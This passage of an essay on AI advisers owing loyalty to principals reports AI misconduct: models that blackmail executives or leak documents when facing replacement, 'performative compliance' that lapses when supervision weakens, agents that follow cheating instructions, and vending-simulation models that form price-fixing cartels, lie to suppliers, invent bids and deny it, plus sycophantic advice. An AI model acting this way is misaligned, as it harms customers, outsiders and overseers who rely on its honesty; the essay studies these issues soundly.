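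Amodei also worries about verification. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian report on his September essay, lists the kinds of international agreement he considered: bans on plainly dangerous uses, joint testing of models before release, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a broader slowdown in development. He thought a broader slowdown was unlikely soon because compliance would be hard to check and states might cheat.

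The two leading AI powers first reacted to his proposal with hostility. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, both responses suggest high enmity. The governments later agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could at least keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

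A government's adviser should also check whether the race is as close as its principal believes. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the view that no other country can currently produce a frontier model. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader that is far enough ahead gives up no safety. A loyal adviser may therefore recommend finishing the tests if the lead is large, but haste if it is small. A lead over China does not slow the race among American companies, though the US government could do that with a rule that binds them all.

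Some of the people who tell governments how close the AI race is also sell what governments would use to compete in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told the president that "America Must Win the AI War". It ran the day after Wang attended Trump's inauguration. Wang may have been right and sincere, but his company stood to gain from more spending on AI. An adviser with a duty of loyalty to the government would have to set such interests aside, and could restrain the government if the danger of losing the race turned out to be exaggerated.

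### Loyal systems that harm people together

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it does what its operator wants, and socially aligned if it also takes account of its effects on other people. The loyal advisers in the three games are directly aligned, but their advice often leaves outsiders worse off. Korinek and Balwit argue that better engineering can help with direct alignment, but that social alignment needs governance because it usually involves conflicts between individuals and groups. They propose enforcing existing norms against the people who build and operate AI, and designing new norms that apply to the systems themselves.

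*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives much more extreme examples of the problem, in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they need nothing from companies outside their network, and competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going. Critch calls a process "agent-agnostic" when it doesn't depend much on which agents carry out its parts, and gives wars and economies as examples.

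The delegation case could work this way on a smaller scale. Suppose one company's adviser recommends keeping human recruiters because AI agents reject too many good applicants. If a rival cuts its costs by using the agents and takes the company's customers, most applicants will still end up dealing with AI, so replacing one company's adviser with a kinder one changes little.

A sceptic could object that loyal systems would never let this go as far as extinction. If every automated company served its shareholders, the shareholders would receive the profits and could insist that the company keep them alive. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which every system stays loyal. It is weaker if, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each shareholder would lose money by restraining her own company while the others carried on. It also doesn't apply to people who own no shares.

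In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society without a sudden leap in AI or an openly hostile system. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to care what people want. Those reasons would weaken if AI did more of this work. Each step could look sensible to whoever took it. A company might delegate its purchasing to AI to save money, and a government might automate its offices to keep up with rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could amount to an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take regulation and international coordination.

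*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption could fail, because a country where millions of people had lost their incomes might stop buying what the automated companies made, and its voters might restrict AI while they still could. But a long period of unemployment and unrest would harm many people even if it eventually stopped this loss of power.

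Loyal advisers might not prevent a wider loss of control, even if they saw it coming and warned their principals. They should certainly warn a company that it may lose control of its own purchasing, but the company has less reason to act on the wider loss. Suppose 10,000 similar companies each contribute equally to that loss. A company that refused to delegate would prevent only a ten-thousandth of the harm, most of which would have fallen on other people, and would give up all the savings from delegating. Its adviser could describe the whole danger accurately and still recommend delegation.

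An adviser to a national government would have more reason for caution if it treated the interests of all the country's people as the government's own. It could recommend a limit on delegation that bound all 10,000 companies at once. If a rival state then pulled ahead by delegating more, the government would have to decide how large a lead it would accept to keep the limit.

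## Where the law and professional codes stop loyal service

The loyal adviser discussed so far could recommend whatever best served its principal, but the law and professional codes bar human fiduciaries from serving a principal in some ways. *Lawful loyalty* is loyal service that stops short of acts the law forbids. How much such limits protect outsiders depends partly on whether they forbid, require or merely permit something, and on whether they cover advice as well as action.

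### Agents and unlawful orders

Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a promise to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable, and that the principal's orders don't excuse an agent who commits a wrong.

Section 8.09 by itself only permits the agent to refuse. If a factory owner tells a worker to dump solvent in a river, section 8.09 lets the worker refuse without breaching his duty to the owner, but environmental law requires him to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that agency law developed on the assumption that every agent has legal obligations of his own. An AI agent has none, because software isn't a legal person, so section 8.09 would let it refuse to dump the solvent, but no law would require it to.

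In the testing case, if a statute requires the three months of tests, an engineer may refuse when the head of the company tells her to skip them. If no statute requires them, the order is lawful, and she has a duty of obedience to follow it. In the delegation case, a recruiter may refuse an order to reject every applicant over fifty, because American law generally forbids such a rule, but may not refuse an order to reject applicants who spell poorly.

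The rule covers what agents do on instruction. If the head of the company only asks whether skipping the tests would be profitable, an honest answer is usually lawful, but an adviser who urges her to commit a crime may become an accomplice.

### Directors and profitable lawbreaking

Directors face a stricter rule. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* (2006), shareholders challenged the roughly $130 million that Disney paid its president, Michael Ovitz, when he left after 14 months. The directors won, but the court endorsed a definition of bad faith that includes acting with intent to break the law. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but, as the online textbook Open Casebook explains, not for acts in bad faith. A director who knows that a law requires the tests and votes for the early launch anyway may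 therefore have to pay for the company's losses, while one who carelessly overlooks the law may owe nothing.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011) concerned a coal company with a poor safety record, where an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine had killed 29 people. The judge, Leo Strine, wrote that a director can't be loyal to a Delaware company by knowingly making it seek profit through breaking the law. According to Delaware Business Court Insider (2011), he found that the shareholders had probably stated a claim that the directors failed to monitor the company's legal compliance.

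That claim belonged to Massey, not to the miners' families. It came up because Massey was about to merge with another company and shareholders disputed the claim's value. The rule therefore protects outsiders only by treating lawbreaking as a wrong against the company.

Directors may not knowingly cause the company to break the law, and they must make a good-faith effort to watch for violations by others. A board that hands hiring to AI agents and deliberately never checks whether they discriminate could face a claim like the one against Massey's directors. Both duties bind the directors, but they also affect what a loyal adviser can recommend. The adviser can't count the profit from a violation as a reason to go ahead, because the directors may not pursue it.

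In 1982, the prominent corporate law scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers should break an ordinary regulation if the company would still profit after paying the penalty. They reasoned that the penalty shows how much lawmakers want companies to sacrifice to comply, so compliance in such a case would cost more than lawmakers thought it was worth. They excluded violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves.

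The argument that penalties are prices is most plausible for a delivery company that double-parks its vans and pays the tickets. But it works only if the expected penalty matches the harm, and DuPont could expect to pay for only a small fraction of the harm from PFOA. The law also doesn't treat a penalty as a price that buys permission to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Delaware charters companies only for lawful business and that courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

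### Lawyers, therapists and engineers

Rule 1.2(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer to advise or help a client to do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. She may still explain the legal consequences. If skipping the tests is a crime, she can tell the head of the company what the sentence is, but she can't recommend skipping them or explain how to get away with it. The rule doesn't cover violations that are neither criminal nor fraudulent, such as most breaches of contract. If the only penalty for skipping the tests is a civil fine, Rule 1.2(d) doesn't stop the lawyer from recommending that the company skip them, even though *Massey* forbids the directors to do so.

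Rule 1.6(b) permits a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, even if the client is doing nothing illegal. The official commentary's example is a client that has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may also reveal certain crimes and frauds that would cause serious financial loss, if the client has used her services to commit them. A lawyer at the AI company could therefore warn a regulator about a model that was almost certain to injure people. A 1 percent chance of disaster probably wouldn't qualify, however many people it would kill. The model rule also lets her keep quiet, although a few states require disclosure in some cases.

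Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to give candid advice and permits her to raise moral, economic, social and political considerations. She can tell the head of the company that the early launch would be legal but wrong. Another rule lets her withdraw if the client insists on a course she finds repugnant. These rules are good evidence that loyalty is compatible with moral advice, but a lawyer who gives only the legal answer usually still complies with Rule 2.1.

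Therapists must sometimes protect an outsider from a patient. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist at a university hospital that he planned to kill a young woman. Campus police questioned him and let him go, nobody warned her, and two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them or calling the police. This duty concerns the therapist's own actions, regardless of what he has advised the patient.

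In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court declined to impose a duty to warn where the threat named no particular victim. A county had released a boy who said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The people an untested AI model might hurt are just as hard to identify in advance, and the head of the company isn't planning violence against them. A duty like the one in *Tarasoff* might require an AI adviser to act if a user said he was going to poison a named colleague, but it wouldn't help the rejected applicants in the delegation case.

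The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers does more to restrain race advice. It requires engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. They must also be faithful agents or trustees for their employers and clients, but that duty ranks below public safety. If somebody overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

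This duty covers advice as well as action, and it applies even if the dangerous plan is lawful. An engineer who believed public safety required the three months of tests couldn't recommend cutting them. The society's code binds only its members, however. State licensing boards enforce similar rules against licensed engineers, but most people who build AI in the United States don't need a licence. The code would also help less in the delegation case, because rejecting a supplier or job applicant doesn't normally endanger anyone's life or property.

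### Law-following agents and henchmen

Legal and professional limits work on people partly because people can lose their money, licences or freedom. O'Keefe and colleagues propose building a limit into the AI agent instead. They mean agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert can. Even if such an agent is loyal, its developer has to choose what it does when breaking the law would serve its principal.

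A *Law-Following AI* refuses to commit a crime, whether its principal ordered the crime or it was just the easiest way to do a lawful job. An *AI henchman* breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal on balance. It may still obey most laws, like a drug smuggler who drives under the speed limit because he could lose his cargo in a traffic stop. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to a figure described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, the "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. Easterbrook and Fischel wanted managers to take much the same attitude to regulation.

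A henchman applies the exposure condition to every act, legal or illegal, while a law-following agent first rules out the illegal acts and applies the condition only to the rest. If a statute requires the three months of tests, a law-following adviser won't recommend skipping them, even if the early launch would earn $300 million and nobody would find out.

AI henchmen could be more dangerous than human accomplices. They have no selfish reason to testify against their principal for a shorter sentence, and she may be able to erase their memories. They might even hide their crimes from her, so that she could truthfully deny knowing about them. In one of the article's scenarios, set in 2028, a 16-year-old called Kendall posts a screenshot of his cryptocurrency profits in a chat group. An AI agent working for criminals finds out who he is, makes fake pornographic images of him, and extorts $90,000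 from him by threatening to send them to his family and classmates.

Most people would be horrified to learn that their agent did something like this, but many might not mind if it cut a few legal corners for them. Any legal limit can get in the way of what a principal wants, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for AI henchmen if developers are free to sell them.

Before the law could require AI agents to follow it, it would have to define what it means for software to break the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that telling AI to follow the law is currently like telling cows to follow it. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but not necessarily rights. For crimes that require intent or knowledge, one solution is to judge the agent by what it does. For example, an agent would break a rule against deceptive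 selling if it made a false statement to get somebody's money when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

O'Keefe and colleagues wouldn't require AI agents to obey every law. They care most about the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and they would consider letting an agent take some legal risks. Where the law is unclear, an agent might predict how a court would rule, but it couldn't base that prediction on bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

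In August 2025, more than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a worry that automatic obedience would resemble perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. Another worry was that calling AI agents legal actors could draw attention away from their developers.

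Developers could restrain AI agents with moral values instead of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about its meaning, whereas a few companies would choose the values. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many critics saw this as a sign that the company was imposing its employees' politics. But relying on the law may leave outsiders unprotected from harms that legislatures have not dealt with.

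### Design, liability and government

Liability for AI agents' crimes would also be weaker when harm goes undetected or companies can't pay, so O'Keefe and colleagues don't want to rely on lawsuits alone. They borrow legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's distinction between punishing behaviour and designing things to make it difficult. For example, a fine punishes drivers after they speed, while a speed bump slows everyone down beforehand.

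One proposal is to require AI agents to pass a test before anyone can use them in high-stakes jobs. Courts could let people cancel contracts that an AI henchman had talked them into, and government agents could refuse to deal with any AI agent that lacked a certificate. Chips might also be designed not to run uncertified agents.

But the proposal is least definite about private companies, which are the principals in both the testing and the delegation case. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure what testing, if any, the law should require of them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan don't claim that the law should ban companies from using henchmen, since police and civil suits can provide a significant check. Some participants at the workshop thought liability could give companies adequate incentives. Others doubted it because insurers will often pay the damages, and insurance against cyberattacks doesn't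 seem to have made companies much more careful.

The case is much stronger when the AI works for a government. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. To punish him for being rude, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably cover the damages. But the prisoner can't sue an AI warden, because it isn't a person. In their example the state is immune and the medical staff aren't liable because the forged note deceived them, so nobody has to compensate him.

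Human officials are also a check on their superiors. A president who wanted a rival killed would need soldiers to do it, and those soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. AI henchmen would have neither reason to refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress pay for government AI agents only if tests show that they follow the law, at least for work such as surveillance, prosecution and running prisons.

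Requiring an AI adviser to follow the law would protect people from crimes by their own government, but it would restrain advice about arms races less. According to the Cambridge workshop report, international law requires states to check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it. A law-following adviser therefore couldn't recommend skipping that review to get ahead of a rival, but it could still recommend building the weapon as quickly as the review allowed.

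An AI adviser to the government could also recommend delegating work to AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether governments should simply avoid such agents. They doubt this, partly because foreign rivals may adopt them anyway and leave the United States with little choice. They present law-following design as a way to make adoption safer. The adviser could make the same argument without breaking any law.

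### Whether developers can build such agents

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal part of the proposal is workable. In Spain, investment funds and some other entities already lack legal personhood but own separate assets and can be sued and fined in their own name. Britain's authorised unit trusts are similar. A regulator could treat an AI agent as a fund of this kind, approve it before release, and take any fine from money the developer had set aside.

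Hernandez Delgado's main objection is that O'Keefe and colleagues call law a more legitimate guide for AI than values but give no technical reason to think developers can make a system follow it more reliably. She cites Anthropic's tests of AI models in simulated companies, where some models blackmailed executives or leaked confidential documents when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. Direct instructions not to do so only partly reduced this behavior, so AI agents may disregard statutes too.

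She calls one likely result "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing but stops when supervision weakens. A certificate based on the test would then be misleading. More encouragingly, when researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help in violating the laws of war, most of the models refused more than 90 percent of them. But those requests were blatant, and a real user could split an illegal plan into harmless-looking steps. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that current training methods can't guarantee lawful behaviour, so the dispute is partly over how much protection an imperfect method would give. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that the problem persisted after she wrote.

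Hernandez Delgado would test agents under varied and hostile conditions, keep monitoring them after release, and let regulators restrict or withdraw them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations should measure whether systems uphold legal rules, not just how well they do legal work. For example, a model that can pass a law exam may still help its user forge a contract.

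Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. If a statute requires "three months of safety testing", an agent could follow the letter by running a trivial test every day for three months. To follow the spirit, it would have to decide which dangers the tests were meant to find and how thoroughly to look for them. In her view, this brings back the disputes about values that the law was supposed to avoid. It does bring back some of them, but judges routinely interpret statutes in light of their purpose and a company that disagrees can appeal, whereas an AI developer's private list of values has no comparable procedure.

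### Harmful advice that breaks no law

Even an adviser that always followed the law would give much of the same advice about races and delegation. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "many immoral actions are legal, often rightfully so". If no law requires the three months of tests, a henchman and a law-following adviser may both recommend cutting them, for the same reasons. Keeping loyalty within the law also does little to stop two companies from cutting voluntary tests when each fears the other will.

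In the delegation case, hard bargaining and the rejection of good applicants would usually remain lawful, and making the AI agents more lawful can even give the company more reason to use them. In that example, the agents would save the company 80, their mistakes would cost it 50, and suppliers and applicants would lose 200. Suppose 40 of that 200 comes from accidental discrimination for which the company would have to pay in full. The agents would then cost the company 90, so a loyal adviser would recommend against them and outsiders would lose nothing. If a better design removed only the discrimination, the cost would fall to 50. The loyal adviser would then recommend the agents, and outsiders would lose the remaining 160.

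An adviser may also help to change the law it follows. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents may come to produce and enforce laws as well as obey them, and so shape the rules that govern their own behaviour. This could begin with ordinary lobbying. If a bill would make the three months of tests compulsory, a law-following adviser could recommend campaigning against it, draft the company's letters to Congress, and recommend the early launch once the bill failed.

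## Experiments on serving one party when others pay

The loyal adviser in the earlier examples calculates perfectly and cares only about its principal. Real people and AI systems are less consistent, and several experiments have measured what they do when helping one party harms another.

These experiments are easy to misread because people may harm an outsider while serving a principal for different reasons. Suppose a letting agent keeps a tenant's deposit on thin grounds. She may believe she has a duty to the landlord to keep it, find it easy because she will never meet the tenant, or just be following the landlord's instructions. If she acts from a belief in her duty, changing her legal duty can change her behaviour. But if the reason is distance or obedience, she would probably have kept the deposit whether or not she was legally a fiduciary.

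### Directors who felt bound by law

Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, tested belief in a duty most directly. His participants were 34 directors of Fortune 200 companies attending a training seminar. On average, they had served on six boards. He randomly assigned half to answer as a director of a listed company and half as a partner in a private partnership. Each then voted on two cases.

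In the first case, the firm owns one of the last stands of old-growth forest in Oregon, and a temporary gap in federal rules lets it sell the trees for timber. In the second, its factory releases a chemical called Toxin B. No agency regulates Toxin B, but university studies have found it as dangerous as a carcinogen that the government has just restricted. Removing the toxin would cut profits every year. In both cases, the firm's lawyers and accountants had already counted the effects of good and bad publicity, and harming outsiders was still profitable.

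Of the 17 people who answered as directors, one voted to keep the forest, compared with seven of the 17 who answered as partners. Two directors voted to remove the toxin, compared with 14 partners. When Rose interviewed them afterwards, every participant recognised the ethical problem. Most of the directors found it upsetting but said they had to meet their legal obligations to shareholders. One, a lawyer, said that "my personal desires cannot drive my choices or appear to drive my choices". None of the partners mentioned legal liability.

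The interviews support the view that belief in a duty drove the directors' votes, though blaming the law is also an attractive excuse. The experiment also changed whose money was at stake. A partner who votes to remove the toxin gives up some of her own money, while a director gives up other people's, and many people would hesitate to be generous with money that isn't theirs even if no law stopped them. The partners also had duties, since American law makes partners fiduciaries to one another.

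Some partners may have voted to look good. When Rose asked how most other partners would vote on the toxin, only eight of the 17 expected them to remove it. He suggests that people project their own hidden views onto others in such answers. If the guesses reflect partners' real views better than the votes do, the gap between partners and directors shrinks from 70 to 41 percentage points, which is still large. The forest result is less certain. Rose reports a probability of less than one in a thousand that chance produced it, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives about one in 25.

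The one director who voted against profit in both cases said that the estimates were probably wrong and left out the long-term effects of harming society. He may have been right about the estimates, but he may also have been presenting a moral aim as a financial forecast, as Schanzenbach and Sitkoff fear trustees will do. He was the only director with the title of Social Responsibility Officer, and Rose thinks the title may have made him feel less bound to maximise profit and more bound to protect society.

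Rose measured what directors believed the law required, in cases where they had almost no business reason for restraint. An AI adviser told that it owes a company a fiduciary duty might have learned the same belief from its training text, but an experiment on 34 people can't show whether it has.

### Harm at a distance

Delegation can hurt outsiders even when nobody appeals to a duty. For *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal who would feel mean giving a stranger nothing can hire an agent to do it, and the agent can tell himself that the money was not his to give away. Hamman and colleagues propose that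 people delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour.

Agents don't always make things worse for the recipient. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, also let principals choose between making the decision and passing it to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did. They also gave less than people in the standard version of the game, where no one can delegate, so the stingier principals seem to have kept control. A company choosing an AI adviser is probably more like the principals in the experiments of Hamman and colleagues, because it can keep trying advisers until it finds one that suits it.

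People who delegate to a machine can also avoid saying what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which they showed about 1,400 people ten die rolls and paid them one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they controlled by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of examples to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

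About 95 percent of the participants who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who wrote rules, half of those who chose examples, and 15 percent of those who used the dial. To cheat with rules, a participant had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", but with the dial she only had to say that she wanted profit. Similarly, the head of the AI company in the testing case never has to mention the tests if she asks her adviser for the most profitable launch date.

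Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected honesty to fall among the people who wrote rules, but it did. Vague instructions can't explain this, because these people had to spell out every lie. Honesty may have fallen because telling a program to lie feels less like lying than doing it oneself.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have looked honest about 14 percent of the time. But many participants clearly weren't choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dial users who cheated chose maximum profit. If they had picked at random among the six dishonest settings, only one in six would have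 chosen it.

### Agents that do as they are told

Köbis and colleagues then compared human and machine agents that received instructions in ordinary language. They had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task and recruited another 975 to carry them out, with a bonus for doing so. The Max Planck Institute reports that 42 percent of the human agents complied with instructions to cheat fully, compared with 93 percent for the language model GPT-4.

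Cheating in the die-roll game takes money only from the research budget, but in a second game it harms an outsider. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, and 35 percent of the reported amount went to the Red Cross. Hiding income therefore took money from a charity that most participants strongly supported. When instructed to cheat fully, 26 percent of human agents complied, and GPT-4 did so in 61 percent of its answers.

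The simplest explanation for GPT-4's behaviour is that it was following instructions. It gained no money from cheating, and the principal asked for a result without appealing to a fiduciary duty. Obedience benefited the outsider when the principal gave honest instructions, which humans and GPT-4 both followed more than 96 percent of the time.

Principals behaved much the same whether their agent was a human or a machine. In the die-roll game, Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In the tax game, people wanted to declare 83 percent of their income on average when the agent was a machine and 85 percent when it was a human. The larger difference came from human agents who refused to cheat, even though refusing cost them their bonus.

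Suppose a manager delegates hiring and wants to reject everyone who has been out of work for a year. Some recruiters would quietly ignore the order or interview a few of those applicants anyway, while an AI agent might apply it to every applicant. An adviser loyal only to the company would see the recruiters' resistance as a drawback of employing them and a reason to replace them, even though that resistance protects applicants.

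Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. They added one of three messages to the instructions: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting. The ban worked best, especially at the end of the user's own instructions. GPT-4 usually refused to cheat in the die-roll game after any of the messages. The other models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually kept cheating unless the ban came at the end. A general sentence about the public good may therefore do little to restrain an adviser whose other instructions conflict with it.

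Developers have since replaced all four models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The demand for dishonest agents may last longer. In a further experiment, principals chose an agent after seeing how each had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This is consistent with the prediction by O'Keefe and colleagues that many people would buy AI henchmen.

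### A year of running a vending machine

A simulation called Vending-Bench gives newer models much more room to decide how to serve an owner. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a guide to the current version, describes how a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with disruptions. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and its score is the average of five runs. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

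Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in the Arena and raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to the news site Futurism. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later, denied having done so. Its owner and the owners of the other machines in the cartel gained, while customers paid more, much as outsiders lose in the joint-gain game.

Later models' conduct was mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report by the company that runs the simulation, found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models, and showed no sign of their deceptive tactics. Those tactics returned with a later model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a competing distributor and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could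 dictate. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

All of these models had an owner to serve and a balance to maximise, yet they differed considerably in how they treated suppliers and rivals. The instruction to make money therefore can't explain everything they did, and the differences probably come from how Anthropic trained each model. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests developers can build an agent that serves its owner without lying to everyone else.

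However, Opus 4.8 made less money, so an owner who chose by score alone would have picked a different model. Honesty may have reduced its profits, but it may also just have been weaker at some tasks. Andon Labs found that it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning in which lying to suppliers would not help. Vending-Bench also doesn't show how much a loyal instruction contributes, because it compares different models with each other, not a loyal model with a neutral one.

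### Advice that forgets the other person

An adviser can also harm an outsider by flattering its principal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models approved of the user's actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or illegal acts.

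The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, under the same title, describes one of the comparisons in detail. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer of every one of these posts was in the wrong. On average, the models' responses cleared the writer in 51 percent of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a quarrel and imagined they were the person asking for advice. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model that was set either to affirm them or not to. In these live conversations, people who got the affirming model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.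 The effects were larger when people only imagined the quarrel.

The affirming model was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may explain part of the effect, though Cheng and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory. The finding gives some support to the earlier argument that a loyal adviser should tell its principal whom a plan will hurt. If people are less likely to apologize to a friend when the advice doesn't mention that friend, a company might similarly be less cautious when a launch memo doesn't mention the public.

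Flattering a user is not the same as being loyal to him, however. If he loses a friend because a chatbot told him he had done nothing wrong, he has received bad advice, and a duty of candour would count against it. Here a duty to the user could also help the outsider, because the user has something to gain from making peace. But participants trusted the affirming model more, rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make them more flattering without meaning to, and a company that chooses an adviser by its managers' satisfaction could end up with a flattering one.

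### From small games to strategic advice

None of these experiments involved a decision on the scale of the testing case; the die-roll players could gain only 25 cents by cheating. People might take more care when lives are at risk, or they might be more tempted when the prize is $100 million. In Rose's study, twice as many partners protected outsiders when the harm threatened human health as when it threatened a forest, but the number of directors who did so rose only from one to two. If that pattern held in a larger sample, it would suggest that people who feel bound by a strict duty respond less to the size of the harm, which would be worrying in a race to build dangerous AI.

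Most of the AI systems in these experiments acted for their principals, while the advisers in the testing and delegation cases only recommend. Cheng and colleagues studied advice, but it was about personal quarrels, and they measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. A board that receives a flattering memo can also ask its engineers and lawyers, who may disagree with the memo. One adviser could therefore affect a major company decision less than it affects a person chatting alone, unless everyone on the board consults the same system.

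Simulations raise a different doubt, because a model that lies in a game may not lie to a real supplier. A model that recognises a simulation might reasonably play to win, as a poker player does by bluffing. But an adviser can't always tell whether a scenario is real. A government may later use a plan it requested for a war game, and a company may describe a launch it has already decided on as hypothetical. If a model behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real, its principal can get harmful advice by calling the question an exercise.

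Some human agents refused in two different games, each with hundreds of human agents, and gave up money to do so. This result is the most likely to carry over to a company deciding whether to cut its tests. The exact cheating rates, the vending machine prices and the 10 percent drop in willingness to make peace are much less likely to carry over.

### An experiment on the duty itself

None of the AI experiments described above compared the harm to outsiders from systems told they owe a duty of loyalty with the harm from systems given the same task without the duty. Rose's study of human directors came closest, but the directors and partners it compared differed in whose money they were spending as well as in their duties.

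A better version of his study would make every participant a director. Half would read that they direct an ordinary corporation, and half that they direct a public benefit corporation, which must consider outsiders too. Everyone would then vote on Toxin B. The study would need more people, because with 17 in each group a researcher can reliably detect only differences of more than about 40 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 20 points would take about 95 in each group.

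The AI version could reuse the figures from the testing case, in which the expected harm is five times the company's gain. One group of AI advisers would get only the facts and a request for a recommendation. A second would also be told that it owes the company a duty of loyalty. A third would instead be told to recommend whatever earns the company most. If the second and third groups gave the same answers, the duty of loyalty would be having the same effect as an instruction to maximise profit. To test the effect of distance, half of each group would read that the model might injure "members of the public", and the other half that it might injure the patients of a particular hospital.

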